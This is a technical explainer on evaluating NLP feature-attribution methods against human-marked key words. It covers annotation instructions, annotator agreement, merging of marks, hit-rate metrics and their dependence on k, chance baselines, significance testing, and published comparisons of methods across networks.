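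A method tested against the sparser marks will be unfairly charged with some misses, because its top word may be good evidence that the annotator saw no need to mark. Asking annotators to mark all the evidence doesn't fully solve this. Carton and colleagues also studied Wikipedia comments in which annotators had been told to mark all personal attacks. In one comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one. Deleting the marked insult changed a classifier's probability by just 0.001, presumably because the other insult was still there.

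People also leave out words they take for granted. In an example from FEVER, the claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, and the annotator did not mark the album's title in the supporting text. A person can fill in the title, but when Carton and colleagues gave a classifier only the marked words, the probability of its original answer fell by 0.995.

Mohseni and Ragan instead asked experts for words whose removal would make the topic unrecognizable. Taken literally, this would leave many posts with no key words, since a post that mentions both "voltage" and "circuit" is still recognizably about electronics if either word is removed. Occlusion has the same problem with "superb" and "brilliant". The experts evidently didn't take the instruction literally, so each had to decide how loosely to read it.

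### An experiment with seven instructions

Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, tested the effect of instructions directly. They chose 100 film review snippets from SST-2, a two-class version of the Stanford treebank, and 100 questions from CoS-E, all with clear and correct labels. For each text, three Mechanical Turk workers saw the correct answer and each had to mark at least one word.

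Reliable workers were hard to find. When workers needed an approval rate above 80% on earlier tasks, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions had no marked words, although the instructions said that these would be rejected. With a threshold of 95%, the figure was about 1.7%, but some workers still marked only the first word of each text, or random words and punctuation. Chiang and Lee eventually picked workers by hand after a trial of ten tasks.

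They then gave the selected workers seven versions of the instructions. Four were vague and differed only in wording, asking for "words" or "parts" that "support" the answer or are "critical for predicting" it. Two added sample annotations to a vague instruction, with isolated words marked in one version and longer spans in the other. The seventh asked workers to mark a word if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer.

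Chiang and Lee measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people mark the key words in the ten-word review "The acting was dull but the ending moved me deeply". One marks "moved" and "deeply", and the other marks "ending" and "moved". They agree on eight of the ten words, but seven of those are words that neither marked. Two people who each marked 20% of the words at random would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them on average. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which gives (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

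The last two columns of the table show how well two attribution methods agreed with the marks on SST-2. The variant of integrated gradients used here takes the L2 norm for each token, so its scores have no sign.

| Instruction | Words marked, SST-2 | Words marked, CoS-E | Kappa with gradient norm | Kappa with integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the answer | 36% | 32% | 0.42 | 0.39 |
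| Words critical for predicting it | 29% | 43% | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Parts that support the answer | 32% | 30% | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Parts critical for predicting it | 38% | 36% | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 21% | 20% | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Vague, with isolated words as examples | 36% | 33% | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Vague, with longer spans as examples | 45% | 38% | 0.41 | 0.34 |

On SST-2, workers who saw the span examples marked more than twice as many words as those who got the removal instruction. Changing "word" to "part" had no consistent effect. The three workers on SST-2 agreed most under the removal instruction, and sample annotations did not improve agreement. Marks made under different instructions mostly agreed poorly.

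The instruction also affects which method scores higher. Integrated gradients score 0.05 higher than the gradient norm with the removal instruction but 0.07 lower with the span examples, although the classifier and the attributions are the same. This may be partly because Chiang and Lee set the number of top words to the average number that the three workers marked, so longer annotations also meant longer selections from each method. They also kept only the best of the three kappas for each snippet, which raises every method's score above what it would be against a typical worker.

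With only 100 snippets, some of these differences could be noise. Most of the SST-2 findings did not hold on CoS-E, where workers generally agreed more. Chiang and Lee suggest that people agree more about common sense than about what makes a film good.

### Which label do the marks explain?

In most of these collections, the annotators explain the correct label without knowing what any classifier will predict. When a classifier is wrong, an accurate attribution for its prediction will therefore often count as a miss. Poerner and colleagues avoided this problem by dropping the misclassified posts.

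One alternative is to calculate the attribution for the correct label even when the classifier chose a different one. Chiang and Lee did this, and on CoS-E their classifier got only 48.5% of the development set questions right, so perhaps half of the attributions were for an answer it had not given. Those attributions could still show which words raised the score for the right answer, but not why the classifier preferred another.

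Researchers could also ask people to mark the words that support the classifier's answer, whether or not it is right. The marks would then be comparable with the attribution for every text, but researchers would have to collect new ones whenever a new classifier made different mistakes, which reusable benchmarks are meant to avoid.

Some labels are hard to justify by marking words. In the Wikipedia data, a comment without a personal attack has nothing to highlight, and annotators marked less than 5% of the words on average, compared with 35% in comments with an attack. If a classifier relied on "thanks" or "please" to call a comment harmless, its attribution would have almost no chance of a hit. The problem is milder for neutral pairs in e-SNLI, where Carton and colleagues report that people marked 16% of the words, compared with close to 40% for entailment.

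### How far annotators agree

DeYoung and colleagues report kappas between 0.62 and 0.85 for six of the seven ERASER datasets, and describe the agreement as substantial or better. (They collected only one set of comprehensive marks per medical article, so there is no figure for Evidence Inference.)

| Dataset | Kappa | Texts compared | What they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.62 | 199 | each of three workers with the majority |
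| CoS-E | 0.62 | 100 | research team with existing marks |
| Movie Reviews | 0.71 | 96 | each of two annotators with the majority |
| MultiRC | 0.73 | 99 | research team with existing marks |
| e-SNLI | 0.74 | 9,807 | each of three workers with the majority |
| FEVER | 0.85 | 24 | research team with existing marks |

These numbers probably overstate agreement for three of the datasets, because the majority includes the annotator being compared with it. This is clearest for the film reviews, which had two annotators. The natural "majority" of two is the set of words that both marked, so each annotator's marks contain it by definition. DeYoung and colleagues find that an annotator's marks cover 99% of the majority's words. The share of an annotator's marked words that were also in the majority set is more informative. It was 69%, so almost a third of one person's key words were not key words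 for the other.

Agreement also varies a lot between texts. For CoS-E, kappa has a mean of 0.62 and a standard deviation of 0.31, so on some questions the marks match almost perfectly and on others they hardly overlap.

Agreement is lower still where the labels are contested. *Disagreeing Rationales*, the 2026 study of hate speech, uses two datasets. HateXplain has about 20,000 English posts from Twitter and Gab, each labeled by three annotators as normal, offensive or hate speech. HateBRXplain has 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, each with marks from two experts who labeled it as offensive or not. The study reports Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha is 0.49 in English and 0.62 in Portuguese for the marked words, and 0.42 and 0.75 for the labels.

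The English annotators agreed slightly more on the key words than on the posts' labels. The two Portuguese experts, who had a simpler choice of labels, agreed more on the labels than on the words. Agreement on a label is therefore a poor guide to agreement on the reasons for it.

People also disagree when they judge a model's explanations. In a smaller part of the study, five people of different ages, genders and nationalities rated the words a model had highlighted in 40 English posts. For a sexist post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, two gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and the others gave 3, 2 and 1.

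### Merging several people's marks

Counting hits requires deciding whether each word is a key word or not, so researchers with several annotators usually merge their marks. The union keeps every word that any annotator marked, while a majority vote keeps only the words that more than half of them marked. Graded weights instead give each word a number between 0 and 1, such as the share of annotators who marked it.

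*Disagreeing Rationales* prints three annotators' lists of key words for a post that attacks supporters of immigration. The first and third annotators called the post hate speech, and the second called it offensive.

| Words | Who marked them | In the union? | In the majority? | Graded weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| immigration, islamic, progressives, globalists | all three | yes | yes | 1 |
| illegal | first and third | yes | yes | 0.67 |
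| liberal | first and second | yes | yes | 0.67 |
| culture, refugees, idiot | second only | yes | no | 0.33 |

"Idiot" is the only plain insult in the post, and a majority vote removes it. A classifier that flags posts for insults might rely on that word, and its attribution would then score a hit with the union, a miss with the majority and a third of a point with graded weights. The union, however, can include too many words. If one careless worker marks half the text, half the text counts as key words, and such workers do exist, judging by what Chiang and Lee found on Mechanical Turk.

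With ten annotators, graded weights can distinguish a word that nine people chose from one that a single person chose. Mohseni and colleagues took this approach. With two annotators, only three weights are possible, and a strict-majority rule keeps only the words that both people marked.

*Disagreeing Rationales* also examined how merging affects models trained on the marks. The researchers trained BERT models to classify posts while matching their attention weights to the human marks. On the post above, a model trained on majority marks highlighted exactly the six majority words, while a model trained on graded marks and labels highlighted all nine words of the union. This is only one illustrative post, but it shows that a model's highlights can closely follow the merging rule.

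The researchers conclude that softer merging generally helps, but their results are mixed. With one of the two training methods, the overlap with human marks in English, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for majority marks, 0.61 for the union and 0.68 for the best graded version. In Portuguese, majority marks did clearly best, at 0.75, compared with 0.56 for the union and 0.66 for the best graded version. The graded versions also used graded labels and a different training objective, and the researchers used a fixed random seed, so small gaps are weak evidence.

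### Computing a human ceiling

If people disagree this much, we can't expect any method to match every annotator all the time. A hit rate of 0.7 might be disappointing on one dataset and as good as a human annotator's on another. To find out which, one can score an annotator against the others in the same way as an attribution method.

An attribution ranks words, but annotators usually just mark them, without saying which is most important. A simple solution is to pick one of the annotator's words at random and ask how often it would be a hit. For annotator a on one text, this is

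score of a = (number of a's words that are in the others' merged list) / (number of words that a marked)

One then averages over the annotators and texts. For the hate-speech post, the result depends on whether a word counts as a hit when at least one of the other two annotators marked it, or only when both did.

| Annotator | Words marked | Share that at least one other marked | Share that both others marked |
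|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Second | 8 | 5/8 = 0.63 | 4/8 = 0.50 |
| Third | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Average | | 0.88 | 0.66 |

The ERASER figures allow a rough version of this for whole datasets. With three annotators, a word that one annotator marked is in the majority if at least one of the other two also marked it. DeYoung and colleagues give the share of an annotator's words that meet this condition as 0.81 for e-SNLI and 0.65 for BoolQ. For the film reviews, which had only one other annotator, the comparable figure is the 0.69 above.

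For a fair comparison, methods and humans must be scored the same way. If a method's top word is checked against the words marked by any of the three annotators, while each human is checked against the words marked by either of the other two, the method has more words it can match. Leaving out each annotator in turn when scoring the method too, and averaging the results, removes this advantage.

Even then, "ceiling" is a slightly misleading name, because a method can score above it. In the hate-speech post, a method that ranks "immigration" first gets a hit against any annotator or pair of annotators, while the average person scores 0.88 or 0.66. The method has an advantage because it is scored only on its top word, while the human score averages over every word the person marked, including doubtful ones. Asking annotators to name their single most important word would remove this advantage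 at k = 1 and would probably raise their scores.

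## How is a hit rate calculated, and why does it depend on how many words are selected?

Once people have marked the key words, researchers score an attribution method by counting, but they count different things. Most of the counts depend on k, the number of top-scored tokens taken from each text. One method can beat another at k = 1 and lose to it at k = 5, even though each token's attribution score is the same.

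Most of the examples below use a text of n = 21 tokens, of which people marked m = 4. These are the averages for sentence pairs in e-SNLI, according to *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023).

### One token per text

The simplest count uses only the top-scored token:

top-1 hit rate = (texts whose top token is marked) / (all texts scored)

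Poerner and colleagues borrowed this measure from image recognition. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) call it the pointing game in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. They gave a classifier an object category that was present in a photograph, such as "chair", found the point with the highest attribution, and counted a hit if that point lay on a chair. The measure needs very little processing of the scores, which makes it easy to compare methods whose scores are on different scales.

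Zhang and colleagues also tried always pointing at the center of the image. On one collection of photographs this scored 69.5%, presumably because many of them show one large object in the middle. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 68.1% with one of the networks, slightly worse than this rule, which ignores what the image shows. On a harder subset, with smaller objects and at least one other category in view, the center rule's score fell to 42.6%.

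The chance hit rate for k = 1 is the probability that a randomly chosen token is marked, m/n, which is 4/21 or 0.19 in the example. In Poerner and colleagues' newsgroup posts, random tokens were on the human list 6% to 9% of the time. Another of their tests used texts combining sentences from different restaurant and shop reviews. Any word from a review of the right class counted as a hit, and random tokens scored 66% to 70%. A hit rate of 0.75 would be far above chance in the newsgroup test but only slightly above it in the review test.

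The chance rate for a whole dataset is the average of m/n across its texts. Suppose one text has 10 tokens and another has 100, with 5 marked in each. Their chance rates are 0.50 and 0.05, which average to 0.275. Dividing the average number of marked tokens by the average length instead gives 5/55, or 0.09, and a method that guesses at random would then appear to do about three times as well as chance.

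### Counting hits among several tokens

A method that ranks an odd word first and four excellent ones after it gets nothing at k = 1. Most studies therefore select more tokens. If h of the k selected tokens are marked, the common measures for one text are

at least one hit = 1 if h ≥ 1, otherwise 0

precision at k = h / k

recall at k = h / m

token F1 = 2h / (k + m)

Precision is the share of the selected tokens that people marked, and recall is the share of the marked tokens that the method selected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. With k = 5 and h = 2 in the example text, precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. The text also counts as having at least one hit, as it would if h were 1 or 4.

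Intersection over union, or IOU, also comes from image recognition. It is the number of tokens that two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either:

IOU = h / (k + m − h)

DeYoung and colleagues apply IOU to passages. They count a selected passage as a match if its IOU with a human passage is above 0.5, and they calculate an F1 score from the matches. Suppose an annotator marked "a complete waste of time". Selecting "complete waste" gives an IOU of 2/5, which is not a match, while selecting "waste of time" gives 3/5, which is. Token precision is 1 in both cases because the annotator marked every selected token. *Disagreeing Rationales* lists this dependence on a fixed threshold as a drawback of IOU. Another drawback it lists is that neither IOU nor token F1 accounts for some words mattering more than others.

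Average precision needs no k. One goes down the full ranking, notes the precision at each marked token, and averages:

average precision = (1/r₁ + 2/r₂ + … + m/rₘ) / m

where r₁ is the rank of the highest marked token, r₂ the rank of the next, and so on. It equals 1 if the marked tokens take the first m places. DeYoung and colleagues report a closely related number, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which they abbreviate as AUPRC.

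### Chance rates and ceilings

To find the chance of at least one hit among k random tokens, it is easier to calculate the chance of none. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k tokens out of n, and C(n − m, k) of them avoid every marked token. So

chance of at least one hit = 1 − C(n − m, k) / C(n, k)

For k = 3 in the example, the chance of missing every time is 17/21 × 16/20 × 15/19 = 0.51, so the chance of at least one hit is 0.49.

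If k tokens are selected at random, each has probability m/n of being marked, so the expected precision is m/n for any k. Each marked token has probability k/n of being selected, so the expected recall is k/n.

Precision and recall also have upper limits. If k is larger than m, some selected tokens must be unmarked, so precision can be at most m/k. If k is smaller than m, the selection can't include all the marked tokens, so recall can be at most k/m. The table gives each measure's chance rate, followed by its highest possible value.

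| k | At least one hit | Precision | Recall | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19, 1 | 0.19, 1 | 0.05, 0.25 | 0.08, 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.49, 1 | 0.19, 1 | 0.14, 0.75 | 0.16, 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.60, 1 | 0.19, 1 | 0.19, 1 | 0.19, 1 |
| 5 | 0.70, 1 | 0.19, 0.80 | 0.24, 1 | 0.21, 0.89 |
| 10 | 0.94, 1 | 0.19, 0.40 | 0.48, 1 | 0.27, 0.57 |
| 21 (the whole text) | 1, 1 | 0.19, 0.19 | 1, 1 | 0.32, 0.32 |

"At least one hit in the top 10" is almost worthless as a measure here, since 10 random tokens include a hit 94% of the time. Perhaps more surprisingly, the chance rate for F1 keeps rising with k, so selecting every word in a text gives a better F1 than guessing four at random.

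One way to compare rates with different chance levels is to ask how much of the distance from chance to perfection a method covers, as Cohen's kappa does for annotators:

(observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

A rate of 0.80 for at least one hit at k = 5 becomes (0.80 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 0.33. A top-1 hit rate of only 0.46 gives the same result.

Average precision has a chance rate too, and researchers often get it wrong. Bestgen (2015), in *Exact Expected Average Precision of the Random Baseline for System Evaluation*, points out that they usually take it to be m/n. He lists all ten ways to rank five items of which two are relevant, and the mean comes to 0.593, not 0.40. In general, a random ranking puts a marked token at rank r with probability m/n. When it does, the r − 1 tokens above it contain (r − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1) other marked tokens on average. Adding up over all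 the ranks gives

chance rate = (1/n) × Σ [1 + (r − 1)(m − 1)/(n − 1)] / r

This reproduces Bestgen's 0.593 and gives 0.30 for the example text, well above 0.19. The gap is below 0.01 for lists of at least 600 items, but most texts in these comparisons are much shorter. *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings* (Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk, 2025) derives the chance rate for average precision when the ranking is cut off at k, and how much it varies.

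DeYoung and colleagues report the scores of random rankings alongside those of real methods, which shows how each method compares with chance. On the common-sense questions of CoS-E, gradients had an AUPRC of 0.585, slightly worse than the 0.594 for random scores. On e-SNLI, gradients had a lower AUPRC of 0.416, but this was somewhat better than the 0.357 for random scores.

### How two methods can swap places

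Suppose methods A and B both rank the 21 tokens of the example text. A puts the four marked tokens at ranks 1, 8, 9 and 10, and B puts them at ranks 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| k | Marked tokens in A's selection | Marked tokens in B's selection | Higher precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | B |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | B |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | tie |

At k = 1, A has a perfect score and B scores zero. At k = 5, B has found all the marked words, with a precision of 0.80, while A's precision is 0.20, about what randomly chosen tokens would get. If the measure is instead whether there is at least one hit, A scores higher at k = 1 and the two tie at every larger k.

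Average precision gives A (1/1 + 2/8 + 3/9 + 4/10) / 4 = 0.50 and B (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4 + 4/5) / 4 = 0.68. This favors B, but the formula has its own built-in weighting of high and low ranks. If this text is typical, A is the better choice for software that highlights a single word per text, and B is better for showing readers five words.

Published results contain similar reversals. DeYoung and colleagues tested a model that selects words from a film review and then classifies the review from those words alone. The version trained with human marks scored higher on IOU F1 than the version trained without them (0.124 versus 0.012) but lower on token F1 (0.285 versus 0.322). The version trained without human marks probably picked many scattered words that lay inside human-marked passages but rarely covered half of a passage.

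Two versions of a hate-speech model in *Disagreeing Rationales* differ even more. The version trained on words that a majority of annotators marked has an AUPRC of 0.745 and an IOU F1 of 0.141, while the version trained on words that any annotator marked has an AUPRC of 0.239 and an IOU F1 of 0.495. If only one of these measures were reported, either version could look clearly better, depending on the measure.

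### Choosing k

The most common choice is to set k, for every text in a dataset, to the dataset's average number of human-marked words, as Mihaila did. This keeps the ceilings near 1 for a typical text, but it can fail when the texts are short. Mihaila's grammaticality texts are single sentences from CoLA, and k was 15. Several methods had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of about 0.21. They can only have found every marked word in every sentence by selecting nearly all the words. The twelve existing attribution methods (Mihaila counts a random baseline as the thirteenth) have F1 scores between 0.32 and 0.36, and a rule that selects the whole sentence would score about the same.

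Mihaila's method, ExpNet, doesn't use k. It selects every token that it gives a probability above 0.5 of being a key word, and at least one token per text. On CoLA, its precision and recall imply that it selected about two words for each marked one, while the other methods selected between four and five. ExpNet's F1 of 0.47 was clearly the highest, but some of that lead must come from being free to select fewer words. Mihaila also reports a measure that doesn't depend on selection, the probability that a marked token has a higher score than an unmarked one. Random scores would give 0.5, whatever n and m are. By this measure, some gradient-based methods did slightly better than ExpNet on CoLA and on hate speech.

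One could also set k for each text to the number of words that people marked in it. *Mitigation Procedures to Rank Experts through Information Retrieval Measures* (2016) describes this measure, which search engine researchers call R-precision. With k = m, precision, recall and F1 are all equal, and the highest possible score is always 1. In the reversal example, k would be 4, and A would score 0.25 and B 0.75. The drawback is that the number of words the method may select then depends on the annotators' marks, so k can't be set this way for a new text without marks.

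Other studies fix k at a small number. Poerner and colleagues used k = 1, and Bastings and colleagues used k = 1 or 2 for words they had planted themselves. Others select a share of the text, as Zafar and colleagues did when they let highlights cover no more than 10% of it.

### An experiment on k

Kamp and colleagues studied the effect of k directly. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on e-SNLI ten times from different random starting points and kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. They then compared six attribution methods on the test pairs, for which three annotators had marked the important words. Two of the methods change the text, namely LIME and a version of SHAP. The other four are the plain gradient, gradient-times-input, and integrated gradients with and without the final multiplication by the input. (What they call simply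 "Integrated Gradient" is the version without it, so it isn't quite the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed.)

Their measure, agreement@k, starts from the words that at least one of the compared methods selected. Each such word gets the share of methods that selected it, and the shares are averaged. Suppose two methods select four words each and have two in common. The selections contain six different words, two with a share of 1 and four with a share of 0.5, so agreement is 4/6, or 0.67. With no words in common it would be 0.5, which is therefore the lowest possible value for two methods. A little algebra shows that for any pair

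agreement = (1 + IOU) / 2

so an agreement of 0.6, which sounds respectable, means an IOU of only 0.2.

To compare the methods with people, Kamp and colleagues scored each word by the share of annotators who had marked it and broke ties at random. At fixed values of k, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient mostly agreed best with the human marks. Agreement generally rose with k for every method, but LIME and SHAP already agreed closely with the human marks at small k, while the gradient-based methods needed a larger k to do so. Studies that used k = 2 and k = 8 could therefore report quite different gaps between the methods.

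The hit rate rises with k partly because two selections that each cover most of a sentence have to overlap. The human list may also include words that no annotator marked. Annotators marked 4 words on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and when k is larger than the number of words that anyone marked, random tie-breaking presumably fills the remaining places.

Kamp and colleagues proposed letting the scores determine k by selecting every token that scores above both its neighbors and above the sentence's average. This selected an average of 4.5 tokens for SHAP (standard deviation 1.7) and 7.3 for the plain version of integrated gradients (standard deviation 2.6). They consider this range close to the human 4 ± 3, although 7.3 is nearly twice the human average.

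When words were selected by peaks, LIME, SHAP and the plain gradient no longer led the other methods. The largest published gains were for gradient-times-input. Its agreement with the other methods, summed over the pairings, was 0.10 higher than with k = 1, 0.02 higher than with k = 4 and 0.01 higher than with k = 5. These gains don't show that selecting peaks brings a method closer to the words people marked.

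### Phrases instead of words

A year later, in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, the same researchers (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) asked whether methods that select different words still select the same phrases. In one example, no two methods select the same four tokens, but most select a token in "are standing" and another in "are unloading". The researchers used the same data, model and methods as before, and a program that divides sentences into short phrases, or spans. The average text had 24.4 tokens in 15.3 spans. A span counted as selected if the method had selected any token in it.

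Average agreement between methods was 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for spans when tokens were chosen by peaks. Spans are fewer and larger, so they should overlap more by chance. Kamp and colleagues estimated chance agreement by shuffling random selections and got 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for spans. Agreement therefore exceeded chance by 0.07 for tokens and 0.12 for spans.

However, they based the random selections on k = 4, and peaks often select more than that. For gradient-times-input and the plain version of integrated gradients, peaks touched almost 7 of the 15 spans. They also tested a stricter baseline, in which they shuffled each method's scores within a sentence, selected the peaks again, and measured agreement with the original selection. This keeps the number of selected tokens realistic. Averaged over the six methods, the stricter baseline is about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for spans,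 and the methods beat it by only about 0.03 in each case. The advantage of spans seems to come mostly from the easier baseline.

Results against the stricter baseline also cast doubt on the original rule for finding peaks. Plain integrated gradients agreed more with the shuffled scores (0.60) than with the other methods (0.58 or 0.59), and gradient-times-input did little better. Kamp and colleagues traced the problem to negative scores, which lower a sentence's average and let too many tokens count as peaks. They now recommend comparing each peak with the average of the positive scores only. With that change, every method beat its own shuffled baseline, and the average k fell to between 3.3 and 4.6, close to the number of words people marked.

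The methods agreed with people about as much on spans as on tokens. If the methods had mostly missed the human key words by a word or so, switching to spans should have raised agreement.

### Function words, word pieces and text length

Kamp and colleagues also compared which words each method selects in 1,963 noun phrases made up of a determiner and a noun, such as "the ships". The plain gradient selected the noun in 99% of them. In about half of those cases, gradient-times-input selected the determiner, and the two methods seldom selected both words. An annotator who highlights single words will almost always choose "ships", so gradient-times-input scores a miss when it selects "the" instead. If the annotator had marked the whole phrase, both methods would have scored a hit.

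Punctuation also takes up places among the selected tokens, but it can never count as a hit. In their 2023 study, Kamp and colleagues set its human score to zero because annotators had no separate label for it. About 10% of the top four tokens chosen by gradient-times-input and by both versions of integrated gradients were punctuation. The classifier probably doesn't use full stops to classify these pairs, since nearly every sentence ends with one. Kamp and colleagues suggest that these methods may find roughly where the important part of a sentence is but not the exact word.

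A method can score well above chance just by tending to give low scores to function words such as "the" and "of". Suppose that 9 of the 21 tokens in the example text are function words or punctuation, and that people marked none of them. Picking a content word at random would give a hit rate of 4/12, or 0.33, at k = 1, compared with 4/21, or 0.19, for picking any token at random. Random content words would therefore be a more demanding baseline than random tokens, and they would be easy to add.

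When words are split into pieces, one long word can take up several of the k places. If "unwatchable" is split into three pieces and they get the three highest scores, a selection of k = 3 contains only one word. Extending the human mark to every piece then counts one good choice as three hits. Marking every piece also changes the chance rate. In a ten-word text with two marked words, a random word is marked 20% of the time. If one of the marked words is split into three pieces, the text has twelve tokens, four of them marked, and a random token is marked 33% of the time.

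Most studies avoid this by giving each word a single score, but they combine the scores of a word's pieces in different ways, which can change which word ranks first. Mihaila takes the highest score among the pieces, Zafar and colleagues take the average, and *An Investigation of Language Model Interpretability via Sentence Editing* (2020) uses the sum.

The same k selects a larger share of a short text than of a long one. Average text length in ERASER ranges from 16 to 4,761 tokens, depending on the dataset. Five tokens chosen at random would find, on average, 31% of the marked tokens in a text of 16 tokens and 0.1% in a text of 4,761. Length also varies within e-SNLI, where Kamp and colleagues report pairs of 5 to 113 tokens, so selecting five tokens covers the shortest pairs completely. When two methods are scored on the same texts, the lengths are the same for both, but differences in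 hit rate between datasets, or between the labels of one dataset, can easily reflect length alone.

Text length also matters when combining results from several texts. Suppose a method selects exactly the 2 marked tokens in a short text, then selects 20 tokens in a long text and hits 5 of the 20 marked ones. The F1 scores are 1 and 0.25, which average 0.63. Mihaila instead adds up the hits and misses of all texts before calculating F1, which gives 0.32 here because the long text contributes ten times as many tokens. Both calculations are legitimate, but their results aren't comparable.

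### How much of a difference is luck?

A hit rate comes from a limited number of texts, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different number. For a rate p measured on N texts, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / N)

With a hit rate of 0.80 on 150 texts, the standard error is 0.033 and the 95% interval is about ±0.06, or 0.74 to 0.86. Poerner and colleagues' comparison was about this size, with 137 to 150 usable posts for each network. Narrowing the interval to ±0.03 would take about 600 posts.

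Overlapping intervals don't prove that two methods are equally good. When researchers score both methods on the same texts, many texts are easy for both or hard for both, and these don't help show which is better. The comparison depends on how often each method hits where the other misses. For example, if method A hits on 120 of 150 texts and method B hits on 111, their hit rates are 0.80 and 0.74.

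| | Only A hits | Only B hits | Probability of a split at least this uneven if the methods are equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| The methods mostly hit the same texts | 10 | 1 | about 0.01 |
| The methods often hit different texts | 30 | 21 | about 0.26 |

The last column comes from McNemar's test, which treats each text where the methods differ as a coin toss. The two rows have identical hit rates and intervals, but only the first is good evidence that A is better. Readers can't tell from hit rates alone which row applies, so papers need to report the paired counts or a paired test.

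For precision, F1 and average precision, one can do something similar by drawing texts at random from the dataset, with repeats, and recalculating the difference between the methods each time. Drawing whole texts matters because tokens from the same text are not independent, and treating them as if they were makes the intervals too narrow.

Testing many methods also makes it likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. Thirteen methods make 78 pairs, so at the usual 5% threshold one would expect about four significant differences even if all thirteen were equally good. The top score in a long table is probably also partly due to chance.

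None of these intervals accounts for the choice of annotators or the random starting point of the classifier's training. Kamp and colleagues trained ten models but compared the methods on only one. Repeating the whole comparison on several models would show whether a ranking of methods stays the same after retraining.

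## Which methods have matched human key words best, and do the studies agree?

The published rankings conflict. Gradient norms matched human key words poorly in comparisons from 2018 and 2021 but well in one from 2020, and a 2022 paper recommended against using any gradient method for its task. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use the same name for different formulas and define a match differently.

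### Five networks and one set of newsgroup posts

In 2018, Poerner and colleagues trained five networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They then tested attributions on the medicine and electronics posts from Mohseni and Ragan's benchmark. For each network, they used only the posts it classified correctly, which ranged from 137 to 150 of the 188.

The networks were typical of the time. The GRU and LSTM process a text word by word and keep a running memory, which they update through gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much to keep and how much to add. The CNN applies its learned patterns to five-word windows and keeps only the strongest response to each pattern. The QGRU and QLSTM combine short windows with a gated memory.

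The table shows top-1 hit rates for three of the networks. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) sends the class score backward through the network, and LIMSSE is the variant of LIME that samples short runs of words.

| Method | GRU | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.74 |
| Gradient-times-input | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.80 |
| Deleting one word | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
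| LRP | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| LIMSSE | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Random word | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

LIMSSE had the highest hit rate on all five networks, tied with LRP on the GRU. Its lead over LRP was only a few posts on the LSTM and the CNN, but larger on the QGRU (0.84 versus 0.72). LIMSSE did this well only when it used the class scores, and a version that used only the predicted label had hit rates between 0.52 and 0.57.

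When Poerner and colleagues explained the probability instead of the raw class score, the hit rate of gradient-times-input fell from 0.80 to 0.71 on the GRU and from 0.79 to 0.69 on the CNN. This is probably because a word can also raise a topic's probability by lowering the scores of the other 19 topics.

### Why a method can score 0.80 on one network and 0.14 on another

The posts and human lists were nearly the same for every network, so the fall from 0.80 to 0.14 must come from the networks or from how the method handles them. In an LSTM, each entry c of the memory changes with every word:

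new c = f · (old c) + i · g

Here g is the new content from the word, the input gate i controls how much of it enters the memory, and the forget gate f controls how much of the old memory stays. The network passes c through tanh, a function that levels off near 1 and −1, before using it.

Poerner and colleagues suspected that saturation shrinks the gradient. If the old memory contributes 3.6 and the word contributes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, the new memory value c is 4.0. The slope of tanh at 4.0 is about 0.001, so hardly any gradient gets back to the word through this entry. LRP doesn't multiply by the slope, so the word's new content still gets 0.4/4.0, or 10%, of whatever score reaches c. In a GRU the memory always stays between −1 and 1, where tanh is closer to a straight line, which may be why gradients work better there.

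Integrated gradients should correct for saturation, but they raised the hit rate only from 0.14 to 0.21, so saturation may not be the whole explanation. Poerner and colleagues suggest that the 50 steps they used may have been too few.

The gates are another possible explanation. A word changes f and i as well as g, so its gradient also includes its effect on how much the network retains of other words. The version of LRP in this experiment treats the gates as fixed weights and gives them no share of the score. With the gates also fixed, DeepLIFT scored 0.70 on the LSTM and a decomposition method designed for LSTMs scored 0.72. Poerner and colleagues chose this version of LRP because earlier experiments by Ancona and colleagues suggested that LRP works badly on LSTMs when the gates get a share of the score. They did not report both versions on the newsgroup posts, so their results can't separate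 the effect of the gates from that of saturation.

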